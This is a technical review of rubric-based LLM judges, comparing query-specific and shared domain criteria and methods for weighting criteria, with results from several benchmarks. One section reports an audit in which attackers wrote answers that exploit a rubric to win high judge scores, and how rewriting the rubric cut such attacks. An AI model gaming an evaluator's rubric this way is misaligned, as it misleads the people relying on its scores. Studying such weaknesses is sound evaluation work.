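The design of *WritingBench* favors query-specific criteria. Language models wrote the initial queries and then added explicit requirements, such as a tone that children can understand or a particular conference template. The annotators chose between answers based on those requirements, so a checklist generated from the query covers much of what they were looking for. Many real users write a single vague sentence, which provides far fewer requirements for a checklist.

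The two sets of criteria also differed in authorship as well as scope, because experts wrote the fixed criteria and a model wrote the query-specific ones. The query-specific criteria did better even though a model wrote them, but the experiment can't show how the two kinds would compare if the same experts wrote both.

The test weighted every criterion equally, so it doesn't show whether different weights would have helped the domain rubrics. It also didn't include a direct judge, so the domain criteria could have been worse than no criteria.

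For medicine or law, the most important caveat is that the annotators were language specialists judging writing. Politics and law was one of the six domains, but a linguist choosing the better legal document may not notice that it cites the wrong statute. A shared rubric might work better in a field with settled professional standards and annotators who know them.

### Broad, finer and query-specific criteria in medicine

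Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared several levels of detail in health questions. The material came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Judges of different sizes from the Qwen family of open-weight models chose between answers under four conditions:

- no rubric, with a single overall score
- five broad criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions
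- 37 finer criteria that many queries share
- the physicians' criteria for the particular query

Judges were consistently most accurate when they used query-specific criteria. They were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. With the broader criteria, judges often passed both answers on everything, which produced many ties.

This comparison is fairer to shared criteria than *WritingBench* in one respect, because no language model wrote any of the rubrics. But it doesn't measure agreement with human preferences, because nobody voted on the answers. Dhole and Agichtein treated physicians' answers as the good ones and made the bad ones by having a Qwen model answer each query while following rubrics from other, randomly chosen queries.

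An answer made this way might be clear, polite and cautious but full of advice for someone else's problem. A query-specific rubric is well suited to catching that fault, unlike a broad criterion about communication. Two answers from competing medical assistants would usually both be on topic, so query-specific criteria could have a smaller advantage in comparing them. In a related test, the physicians' answers earned only about 37% of the available points on physicians' own rubrics, so real patients or doctors might sometimes have preferred the "bad" answer.

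A larger test with human verdicts also found that detail helps. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of the Yuanbao search service, checked a model's choices on 2,000 pairs of result sets. The model agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric, 74.3% with a rubric stripped of its fine sub-criteria, and 79.3% with the full rubric. So broad criteria can help, but here they gave only about half the gain. Detailed criteria don't have to be written for each query, though, because a shared rubric can be very detailed if all the queries are alike.

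### What an audit of a shared rubric can find

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from five existing methods and one of their own, on four collections of preference data. In one of these, UltraFeedback, a language model supplied the preferences. They checked whether each criterion was well formed, whether different judges gave similar scores, whether the rubric helped predict preferences, and how easily an attacker could exploit it. They counted an attack as successful if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a second model, which did not see the score, confirmed that the answer violated the criterion's intent.

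No rubric did best on everything. The table shows three of the existing methods, and PReMISE's own rubric before and after the researchers rewrote it to resist attacks:

| Rubric | Average number of criteria | Share that apply to a typical query | Agreement between judges (1 is perfect) | Successful attacks | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
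| Inverse CAI | 3 | 63% | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 20 | 58% | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, rewritten | 18 | 58% | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

The third column shows the basic difficulty with shared criteria, which is that they can be too general or too narrow. AgentEval's four criteria are so general that they apply to most queries, and they applied slightly more often to queries from a different collection than to those they were written for. Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria are so narrow that, on average, fewer than one applies to a given query.

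Yet Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy of the six methods. The judge read the rubric and then gave an overall verdict, so it could presumably decide without the rubric when no criterion applied. This would also help explain why the accuracies of such different rubrics were within four points of one another. When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria that had favored the preferred answers in past votes, the accuracy of their own rubric rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, level with the others.

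The rewriting added instructions such as limits on the maximum score and lists of things not to reward. It cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no change in accuracy. A check against human preferences would therefore have missed both the weakness and the improvement, because ordinary answers aren't written to exploit the rubric. This is a good reason to audit a shared rubric, especially if developers will train a model on its scores. The attack figures are rough, though, because when human annotators reviewed violations the second model had confirmed, their majority agreed with it only 72.7% of the time.

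If a team audits a shared rubric only by checking whether LLM judges agree, it may end up with a more consistent judge that is no closer to people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, looked for clauses in a shared rubric that five LLM judges interpreted differently and rewrote them to be clearer, without using human labels. On SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change (estimated difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

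### A narrow field: drilling reports

Oil and gas drilling is much closer to the ideal setting for a domain rubric. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that turns sensor data from a drilling rig into sentences for a daily report. The outputs are all of the same kind, so one set of criteria can fit them.

The judge compares each generated sentence with a reference sentence and gives a score from 0 to 10. In one example, the reference describes lowering equipment from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, while the generated sentence gives 6,250 to 6,350 feet and names different equipment. The judge has to recognize the operation from its abbreviations and decide how serious the wrong numbers are.

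Benzine and colleagues tried three ways of instructing the judge and compared its scores with those of human experts. With the simplest prompt, the judge gave a single score. The second prompt listed eight weighted criteria, based on experts' instructions, and the judge combined them itself. Half the total depended on whether the main operation matched. The third method used the same criteria but calculated the total outside the model.

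Only models with about 70 billion parameters or more reliably followed the field's technical constraints, and they did substantially better with the experts' detailed instructions than with the simple prompt. Small models misapplied the criteria, and the detailed instructions amplified their errors. One criterion counts for half the total, so a judge that misreads the main operation can move the score by five points out of 10. A single overall score might have hidden some of these errors.

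*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* recommends giving large judges detailed expert criteria and using a separate program to add up the scores. But it also reports that the choice of prompt and the way of combining scores caused large shifts in reliability, even among larger judges. The study shows that a shared expert rubric can beat a simple prompt in a narrow field, but it didn't test whether a checklist for each sentence would do better still. The judges also had a reference sentence, which makes their task easier than in most preference tests.

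Even within one field, a shared rubric works better for some qualities than for others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people used three shared rubrics to rate the same answers to questions about culture. On the rubric that the judges could most easily verify, they correlated with individual people 88% as strongly as people correlated with each other. On the two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. An expert writing a domain rubric should therefore expect judges to agree with people more on "states the correct dose" than on "is sensitive to the patient's feelings".

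### How strong does the judge have to be?

The drilling result seems to contradict the earlier evidence that checklists help small judges most. The results probably differ because judges need more knowledge of their own to apply shared criteria. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the checklists that helped small models often contained the expected answer. A shared criterion can't contain the answer to a particular query, so the judge has to supply that knowledge.

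The model size at which shared criteria start to help varies between studies. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which covers quality and security tasks, found that extra guidance in the prompt improved most models with at least 14 billion parameters, while most smaller ones couldn't use it. In the PReMISE experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with the rubric selected from past votes than with no rubric, although two much larger judges did well with it. In the drilling study, the threshold was around 70 billion. These tasks differ in difficulty, and newer models can do more at a given size, so a team has to test its own judge with and without the rubric.

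### Who writes the criteria?

How well query-specific criteria work depends on who writes them. *RubricBench* (2026) compares human-written and model-generated rubrics for the same queries, both query-specific. On 100 pairs, a Gemini judge chose the correct answer 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with the generated ones, barely better than chance. The accuracy of two human evaluators also fell, from 92% to 61%. The judge's 29-point gap is larger than the 10 to 22 points by which query-specific criteria beat global ones in *WritingBench*.

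This doesn't contradict the success of generated criteria in *WritingBench*, where the queries spelled out much of what mattered, but it does mean that criteria written for a specific query aren't always good. When experts write the criteria for each task, judges can apply them fairly well. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, o4-mini and an expert agreed on individual criteria with a kappa of about 0.60, close to the 0.59 between two experts. The obstacle to having experts write criteria is the cost of their time.

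In one example from Dhole and Agichtein's study, a user in labor at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards an answer that tells the user to arrange an urgent transfer with the staff, explains the warning signs and gives specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, wrote a more generic rubric that mentions transfer and warning signs but misses the advice about the cord.

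The generated rubric also has a more basic problem. Five of its ten criteria describe good behavior but carry negative points, which are meant to penalize bad behavior. For example, an answer that meets the criterion "Does not downplay the urgency of complications" loses four points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

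This was probably not an isolated error. When a judge scored physicians' answers to 300 questions, the average was −0.035 with rubrics generated in the same way and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein say the generated rubrics are weak mainly because they are generic, but reversed signs may have contributed at least as much. A developer can easily catch reversed signs by checking whether an obviously good answer gets a good score.

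### Borrowing from a shared bank

Some newer methods generate criteria for each query but draw on a shared store of expert knowledge. Dhole and Agichtein's RubricRAG finds the 20 most similar queries that already have physicians' rubrics and shows those rubrics to the model before it writes a new one. For the question about labor, the resulting rubric included preparing for transport and caring for the mother while waiting.

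Dhole and Agichtein tested the method by comparing the scores that physicians' answers received under generated rubrics and under physicians' rubrics for the same queries. The rank correlation was 0.426 when the model saw no examples, 0.466 when it saw rubrics from random queries and 0.545 with RubricRAG. But the model reasoned before writing in the random-example version and not in the RubricRAG version. With reasoning, RubricRAG reached 0.495, so the advantage of similar examples over random ones was only about 0.03, too small to be sure of on 300 queries.

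Random examples also raised the average score to 0.397, close to that of the physicians' rubrics, so much of the benefit may come from showing the model what a proper rubric looks like. Retrieved examples helped the judge choose the good answers over the constructed bad ones more often than random examples did, but they also made the rubrics more repetitive. One rubric gave points for urging a transfer and deducted points for failing to urge it, which counts the same quality twice.

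*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead shares scoring rules among queries of the same type. A model first sorts each query into one of four types: reasoning from evidence, supporting a decision, high-risk tasks and creative work. The type determines how the criteria count. For decisions, criteria about whether the advice is practical count five times as much as others, and for high-risk tasks, serious violations subtract points. To choose the criteria, the method starts with a pool written for each query, drops those on which LLM judges disagree, and picks the ones that best separate strong systems from weak ones.

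On one set of financial tasks, 49 selected criteria were enough to reproduce a ranking of 15 systems with a correlation of 0.95, while a random selection needed 131. Using fewer criteria reduces the work of grading. The 49 criteria can be used to grade a new system on the same queries, but they don't cover new queries, so they aren't a domain rubric in the usual sense.

The evidence that the method improves agreement with people is weaker. On the legal tasks from *JudgmentBench*, kappa with human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 after Chen and colleagues removed the criteria that judges disagreed about. But the filter only removes criteria, without changing any of the judges' verdicts, and the remaining criteria are probably easier to agree on. The labels also concern single criteria, not preferences. Dropping a difficult criterion that people care about could make the judge worse at predicting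 their preferences.

On the financial reports, where the researchers could compare the scores with a human ranking, the task-specific scoring rules and plain yes-or-no scoring had the same correlation with that ranking (0.8833).

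## Does weighting the criteria improve agreement with people?

Weights chosen without human votes usually raise a judge's accuracy by zero to four points. They seem to help more when they correct a particular fault in the rubric, such as overlapping criteria. Even then, the choice of criteria usually affects accuracy more than the weights do.

### Points from experts

The expert who writes the criteria is the obvious person to set their weights. In *PRBench*, lawyers and finance professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task and gave each criterion a whole number from −10 to 10, excluding zero. To make the numbers less arbitrary, they first chose one of six levels. A critically important criterion is worth 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7 and a slightly important one 1 to 3. Three matching levels of negative points cover faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the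 US tax code.

By definition, an answer that fails a critically important criterion doesn't adequately address the question. But a weighted sum can still score it above an answer that meets the criterion. Suppose one answer meets only a critical criterion worth 8 points, and the other misses it but meets three minor criteria worth 3 points each. The second answer wins 9 to 8.

An independent expert later reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The review covered whether the criteria were clear and valid, so it doesn't show that a second expert would have chosen the same weights.

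Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinFIRST*, a test of AI agents that search for financial information, had experts divide 100 points among the criteria for each question. One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue in 2025. The points are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds Meta's official filings | 10 |
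| Finds the industry report | 10 |
| Extracts Meta's four quarterly figures | 30 |
| Extracts the industry total | 20 |
| Adds up the quarterly figures correctly | 10 |
| Calculates the percentage correctly | 10 |
| Reports 72.45% as the final answer | 10 |

An agent that finds every figure but adds them up wrongly gets 70 points. One that reports 72.45% without any evidence gets 10 or perhaps 20, although a hurried client might prefer its answer. The points are meant to show where an agent's research went wrong, not to predict preferences. Wang and colleagues also report how many questions each agent got completely right. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on that measure, with 71.54%, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 87.59%.

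Some evidence suggests that experts' weights are only loosely related to what other people consider necessary. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a panel of five rated how necessary each criterion was in 60 expert-written rubrics. In 12 of the rubrics, the panel rated all the criteria as equally necessary, so there was no order to compare with the weights. In the other 48, the rank correlation between the experts' weights and the panel's ratings averaged only 0.195, and in 10 it was negative. Ratings from five people are noisy, which lowers the correlation, but a developer still shouldn't assume that one expert's weights reflect a consensus.

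### Weights from a language model

Asking a language model for the weights is cheaper. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages to grade research reports. For each task, the judge first divides the total weight among four fixed qualities: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the results. The judge then writes criteria for each quality, with weights that add up to 1. A criterion weighted 0.3 under a quality weighted 0.4 therefore contributes 0.12 of the total.

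The repetition is there because LLMs assign numbers inconsistently. A model that sets ten weights at once has to consider all ten criteria together, and a small change in how it reads one can affect the other weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues propose a simpler task for the model. They ask it which of two criteria matters more, repeat the question for every pair, and calculate the weights from the answers.

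The model receives the user's query and all the criteria, but none of the answers. It compares each pair of criteria in both orders. If it chooses the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed ratio such as 3. If the model calls the two criteria equal or its choice changes when the order is swapped, the ratio is 1.

Suppose criterion 1 beats criteria 2 and 3, which tie with each other, and α is 3. The ratios form a matrix, in which each entry gives the importance of the criterion in that row relative to the one in that column:

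| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Criterion 2 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion 3 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector multiplies every number in the eigenvector by the same factor. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the factor is 3. The first row gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the second and third rows each give 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

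With these weights, an answer that meets only criterion 1 scores 0.6, while an answer that meets only criteria 2 and 3 scores 0.4. With uniform weights, the second answer would win by two thirds to one third.

The factor of 3 in this example, called λ, also shows that the comparisons are consistent. For K criteria, λ equals K if all the ratios fit together and is larger if they don't. Suppose the model instead prefers criterion 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No set of weights can reproduce this cycle, so λ rises to 4.33 and the three weights come out equal. If the inconsistency exceeds a threshold, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier verdicts and reasons in view, and the new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. (A model with a mistaken idea of what matters in medicine could still be perfectly consistent.)

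For K criteria, the method needs K(K − 1) calls per query, or 90 for ten criteria, and twice as many if the model has to repeat its comparisons. With GPT-4.1, it used between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per query, depending on the benchmark. A developer can then reuse the weights for any number of answers to that query.

### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 setting the weights and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite deciding whether each answer met each criterion. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table shows the accuracy on each benchmark:

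| Benchmark | What the pairs test | Uniform weights | Weights set at once | Pairwise comparisons | Gain over uniform, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Research questions, labelled by experts' votes | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 2.9 |
| RubricBench | Hard requests with misleading surface features | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 2.1 |
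| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle differences in content | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 2.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | Subtle differences between chat answers | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Following exact constraints | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 4.2 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 5.79% is relative and corresponds to the 4.2-point gain in the last row. On average, the pairwise method gained 2.6 points over uniform weights, while asking GPT-4.1 once for all the weights gained only 0.2. Two methods that take less compute than the pairwise one also improved on a single request. Averaging several sets of weights, as Du and colleagues do, gained 1.5 points, and so did asking for coarse levels of importance instead of numbers.

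Comparing each pair of criteria separately helped on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below uniform weights, when the model compared all the pairs in a single call. On the precise-instruction pairs, accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 75.5%, so most of the gain there must have come from something else. One possible source is the prompt's rule that anything the user explicitly asked for outranks general quality. This rule suits a benchmark about following instructions, but it might not suit medical questions, because a patient may forget to ask about side effects.

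ResearchQA is the only one of the six benchmarks whose labels the paper describes as human preferences, and the evidence from it is weak. The reported accuracies are consistent with a set of 169 pairs, with half credit for ties. If so, the 2.9-point gain is equivalent to judging five more pairs correctly. When GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria instead of Gemini, the same method scored 58.0%, slightly below the 58.3% for uniform weights.

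The results are more convincing when taken together. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four other models checking the criteria, and the pairwise weights beat uniform ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain with the four other models was a little under 2 points. The main results may be slightly optimistic because they chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark and don't mention a development set. However, α values of at least 2 all gave similar results.

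Some of the gain probably came from breaking ties. If 15% of pairs tie under uniform weights, and the new weights pick the right answer on 65% of those, accuracy rises by 2.3 points even if no other verdict changes. Breaking ties is a legitimate benefit of weights, but a developer could also do it by asking the judge which answer is better.

On ResearchQA, that simple question seems to work better than any of the weights. Yifei and colleagues' direct judge reached about 71% agreement, while the rubric totals alone reached only 58% to 61% in the newer test. The two studies used different judges and may have used somewhat different pairs, and the newer one counted a partly met criterion as failed. Still, a 3-point gain from weights would not close a gap of ten points or more.

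All six benchmarks used criteria written for each query, so the test doesn't show how pairwise weights would affect a domain rubric. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in specialized fields such as healthcare. They suggest adding comparisons from experts, who may find it easier to say which of two criteria matters more than to assign points.

### Criteria that overlap

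Even well-chosen weights overcount some qualities if the criteria overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with recursive rubric decomposition, which first improves the list of criteria and then reduces the weight of those that overlap.

A language model reads eight sample answers to a query from strong models, then writes criteria for that query. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to distinguish between good answers, so the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "explains the risks" might become "names the drug interaction" and "lists the symptoms that need a doctor". The method then removes near-duplicates and any criterion that favors answers from a weak model over those from a strong one. It stops after rejecting 15 proposed criteria. On JudgeBench,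 the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The researchers base the weights on an upper bound for the chance that the judge picks the wrong answer:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, and μ lists each criterion's edge, which is how much more often it favors the right answer than the wrong one. A criterion that is right 75% of the time and wrong 25% has an edge of 0.5. The matrix Σ describes the noise in the criteria, including how correlated their errors are. The numerator is the square of the total edge, and the denominator is the variance of the total noise. Adding an informative criterion raises the numerator, but it also raises the denominator if it makes the same mistakes as an existing criterion.

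This derivation assumes that every criterion has a positive edge and that no two are perfectly correlated. If the edges were known, the weights that minimize the bound would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Estimating the edges requires preference labels, however, and the method is designed to work without them. It uses only the correlations, which the researchers can estimate by scoring unlabelled answers. The weights are proportional to

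Σ^(−1/2) **1**

where **1** is a list of ones. These are called whitened weights, after a standard transformation that turns correlated quantities into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. The method gives each transformed quantity the same weight and then converts the result back into weights for the original criteria.

Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is independent of both, and all three have the same variance. The calculation gives each of the first two a weight of 1/√1.9, or 0.73, and the third a weight of 1, which scale to about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41 when made to add up to 1. The two overlapping criteria together now account for 59% of the total, instead of 67% under equal weights. This correction is fairly mild. If all three criteria had the same edge, the best weights would be about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49. Under whitening, even two almost identical criteria would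 keep 59% of the total.

The bound is also very loose. If each of these three criteria is right 75% of the time, the bound on the error is 0.73 with uniform weights and 0.72 with whitened ones, although any one criterion alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. So the formula is useful for deciding which way to adjust the weights, but not for predicting accuracy.

Whitening makes no difference if every pair of criteria has the same correlation, because the weights then come out equal. It also ignores how important each criterion is, so it could raise the weight of a criterion that is unrelated to the others because it is irrelevant. Estimating the correlations also takes a lot of data. A rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairwise correlations, and eight sample answers are far too few to determine them all.

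### What refined criteria and weights added

Shen and colleagues tested two judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena:

| Criteria and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Naive rubric, written from the query alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
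| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined rubric, uniform weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined rubric, weights set by an LLM | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Refined rubric, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Replacing the naive rubric with the refined one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the human preferences by 16 points. Weights set by an LLM then added 1.4 points, and whitened weights added 2.5. With 10,200 pairs, a gain of 2.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The naive rubric was much worse than no rubric, so a team that started with one would have gained far more by rewriting the criteria than by adjusting the weights.

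However, the 2.5-point gain could come entirely from ties, which are common with uniform weights and rare with whitened ones. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they scored ties, but the naive rubrics' accuracy on JudgeBench was 42.9% and 41.5%, worse than random guessing, which suggests that ties counted as errors. If 5% of the PPE pairs tied under uniform weights, choosing a winner at random for those pairs would have raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

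The comparison by Yang and colleagues is fairer in this respect because it gives half credit for ties, so choosing at random gains nothing on average. Whitened weights still beat uniform ones by an average of 1.7 points, second only to the pairwise method. Their benefit seems real but modest.

Whitening mattered more when the rubric's criteria overlapped more. When refinement on JudgeBench stopped after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15, GPT-4o's accuracy with uniform weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, probably because the extra criteria repeated earlier ones. With whitened weights, accuracy barely changed, at 73.1%. This suggests that whitening is most useful for long, machine-written rubrics that nobody has edited.

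The choice of sample answers affected accuracy more than the weights did. With whitened weights, accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 62.3% when the sample answers came from GPT-4o alone instead of a mixture of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding problems, so Gemini's answers may have helped by adding correct solutions to the criteria.

### A search engine where weights barely mattered

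The clearest case against weights comes from the Yuanbao search service. *From Relevance to Utility* describes rubrics with positive criteria, each with an importance weight, and negative criteria, each with a deduction. On the 2,000 pairs of result sets described earlier, the researchers also measured how often the model agreed with people when they removed one part of the rubric at a time:

| Rubric | Agreement with people |
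|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Uniform weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one language model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |

The paper concludes that every component is effective, but the evidence doesn't support this for the weights. They improved agreement by 0.3 percentage points on 2,000 pairs, a net gain of about six correct verdicts. By McNemar's test, that gain would be significant only if the weights corrected six verdicts and introduced no new errors.

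Removing the negative criteria lowered the score by 6.5 points, more than 20 times as much, mainly because the judge lost the content of those criteria. Without a criterion about outdated information, for example, the judge can't penalize it, whatever the weights on the other criteria. Negative criteria don't always help, though. On the legal tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4's deductions canceled out the points it gave for better work.

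The Yuanbao test involved sets of documents rather than answers, and the rubrics were unusually detailed. Both features may have made the weights less important.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. Adding up the measurements, after putting them on the same scale and reversing any for which higher values predicted worse outcomes, gave better predictions than expert judges did. On new cases, this sum often did about as well as weights fitted by regression. Choosing relevant measurements and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction mattered most, which is consistent with the Yuanbao result.

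The reason is that weighted and unweighted totals usually resemble each other. Suppose K criteria have equal variance, and every pair has the same correlation r. If the weights w add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted total and the uniform one is

√((1 + (K − 1)r)/K) / √((1 − r)Σw² + r)

The numerator is the standard deviation of the uniform total, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted total. The formula is this simple because the covariance of the two totals equals the variance of the uniform total. The term Σw² measures how concentrated the weights are. For ten criteria, it is 0.1 if the weights are equal and 1 if a single criterion has all the weight.

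If ten criteria have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, and one has a weight of 0.4 while the others have 0.067 each, the first counts six times as much as any other (Σw² = 0.2). The weighted total still has a correlation of 0.92 with the equally weighted total.

In a comparison of two answers, what matters is the difference between their verdicts on each criterion. If these differences follow the same pattern and the totals are roughly normally distributed, the correlation also determines how often the two totals pick different winners. The table keeps the same weights and varies r:

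| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs on which the winner changes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the weights change the winner on only 13% of pairs. If the weighted total is right on 60% of those and the uniform total on 40%, accuracy rises by 2.6 points. That gain is respectable compared with the studies above, but detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,500 pairs.

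Unequal weights also make the total more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge makes independent errors of equal size on every criterion, the error variance of the total is proportional to Σw², which the weights in this example double. The important criteria must therefore be ones the judge can apply reliably. On ResearcherBench's expert-weighted criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that two LLM judges agreed on 74% of verdicts on the least important criteria and 81% on the others. But on reports from the strongest of the three systems, the judges' kappa for the most important criteria was only 0.31. When a developer compares two strong systems, much of a weighted total may depend on verdicts that another judge would dispute.

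The first row of the table shows that weights matter when criteria are negatively correlated, so that an answer that does well on one tends to do badly on another, as with thoroughness and brevity. The weights then decide the winner on a large share of pairs. The ibuprofen example fits this pattern, since one answer had the safety information and the other had the better layout. A domain rubric for medicine probably needs weights more than one for essays, if the medical answers a developer has to compare tend to be less readable when they have better warnings. The developer can find out whether weights matter by checking how often the two sets of weights pick different winners, which requires no human votes. If they differ on 3% of pairs, switching between them can't change accuracy by more than 3 points.

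### A test close to the three-way comparison

*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a checklist, a uniform domain rubric and a weighted domain rubric on the same material. It evaluated AI systems that write survey articles summarizing the research on a topic. A language model produced a fixed rubric for each of ten disciplines by adapting general aspects of quality from earlier evaluation methods, using 100 published surveys per discipline.

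The weights came from another model's preferences rather than human votes. Gemini 3 Pro compared the AI-written surveys two at a time, and the researchers looked for weights that gave the higher score to the survey Gemini preferred.

Seven computer-science researchers then provided a ranking of the systems by the outlines of their surveys. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored the same material in five ways. Concordance is the share of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order:

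| Instructions to the judge | Concordance with experts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 43.9% | −0.13 |
| A prompt adapted to the discipline | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| General aspects, uniform weights | 77.3% | 0.70 |
| Discipline rubric, uniform weights | 80.2% | 0.77 |
| Discipline rubric, weighted | 81.0% | 0.77 |

The discipline rubric gained 2.9 points over the general aspects, and the weights added another 0.8. Both gains are small for a study of this size. If the experts ranked all 11 systems in the benchmark, there were only 55 pairs, and 0.8 points is less than half a pair. Giving the judge any guidance at all produced by far the largest improvement, but the starting point was unusually weak because the overall score did worse than chance.

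The general aspects are also the same for every topic, so the study compares a broad shared rubric with a narrower one. It can't show whether a query-specific checklist, with criteria written for each survey topic, would have done better than either.

Weighting could make little difference to the scores for outlines, because the rubric has only three aspects for them. If three aspects have pairwise correlations of 0.6 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted and uniform totals have a correlation of 0.99. Weights could matter more for the full text, which has five aspects, but the judge agreed with the experts much less on full texts than on outlines. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the experts themselves disagreed about what makes long texts good.

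In nine other disciplines, where 22 experts judged the outlines, the weighted rubric reached a concordance of 83.2%. The main results for those fields don't include a version with uniform weights, so they support the rubric as a whole but don't show whether the weighting helped.

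## Can weights be learned from human preferences?

*SurveyLens* took its weights from another model's preferences. A team that has collected human votes to check its judge can use some of them to set the weights instead. This works best with at least a few hundred votes on the kind of task the judge will grade. In the largest test, verdicts based on fitted weights matched human labels about 5 percentage points more often than the judges' own verdicts. Most of that gain came from a few datasets, though, and weights that suit one dataset can be wrong for another.

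### Fitting weights to votes

The judge first decides which criteria each answer meets. A logistic model then predicts which answer people will choose from the differences between the verdicts:

P(A preferred) = σ(Σ β_k (v_k(A) − v_k(B)))

The verdicts v_k are 1 or 0, as before. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%. The β values are the weights, and software looks for the weights that make the recorded votes most probable. A criterion that both answers meet, or both miss, adds 0 to the total.

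Suppose voters see pairs of answers about medicines that differ on only one criterion at a time. The numbers are invented:

| The answers differ only on | Voters who choose the answer that meets it | Odds | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of the interaction | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Offering alternatives | 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Being easy to read | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |

Each β is the natural logarithm of the odds. If answer A has only the warning and answer B has only the other two qualities, B wins by 2 to 1 with equal weights. With the fitted weights, A wins by 1.39 to 1.25, and the model predicts that 53% of voters will prefer it. Real pairs usually differ on several criteria, so the software has to estimate all the weights together.

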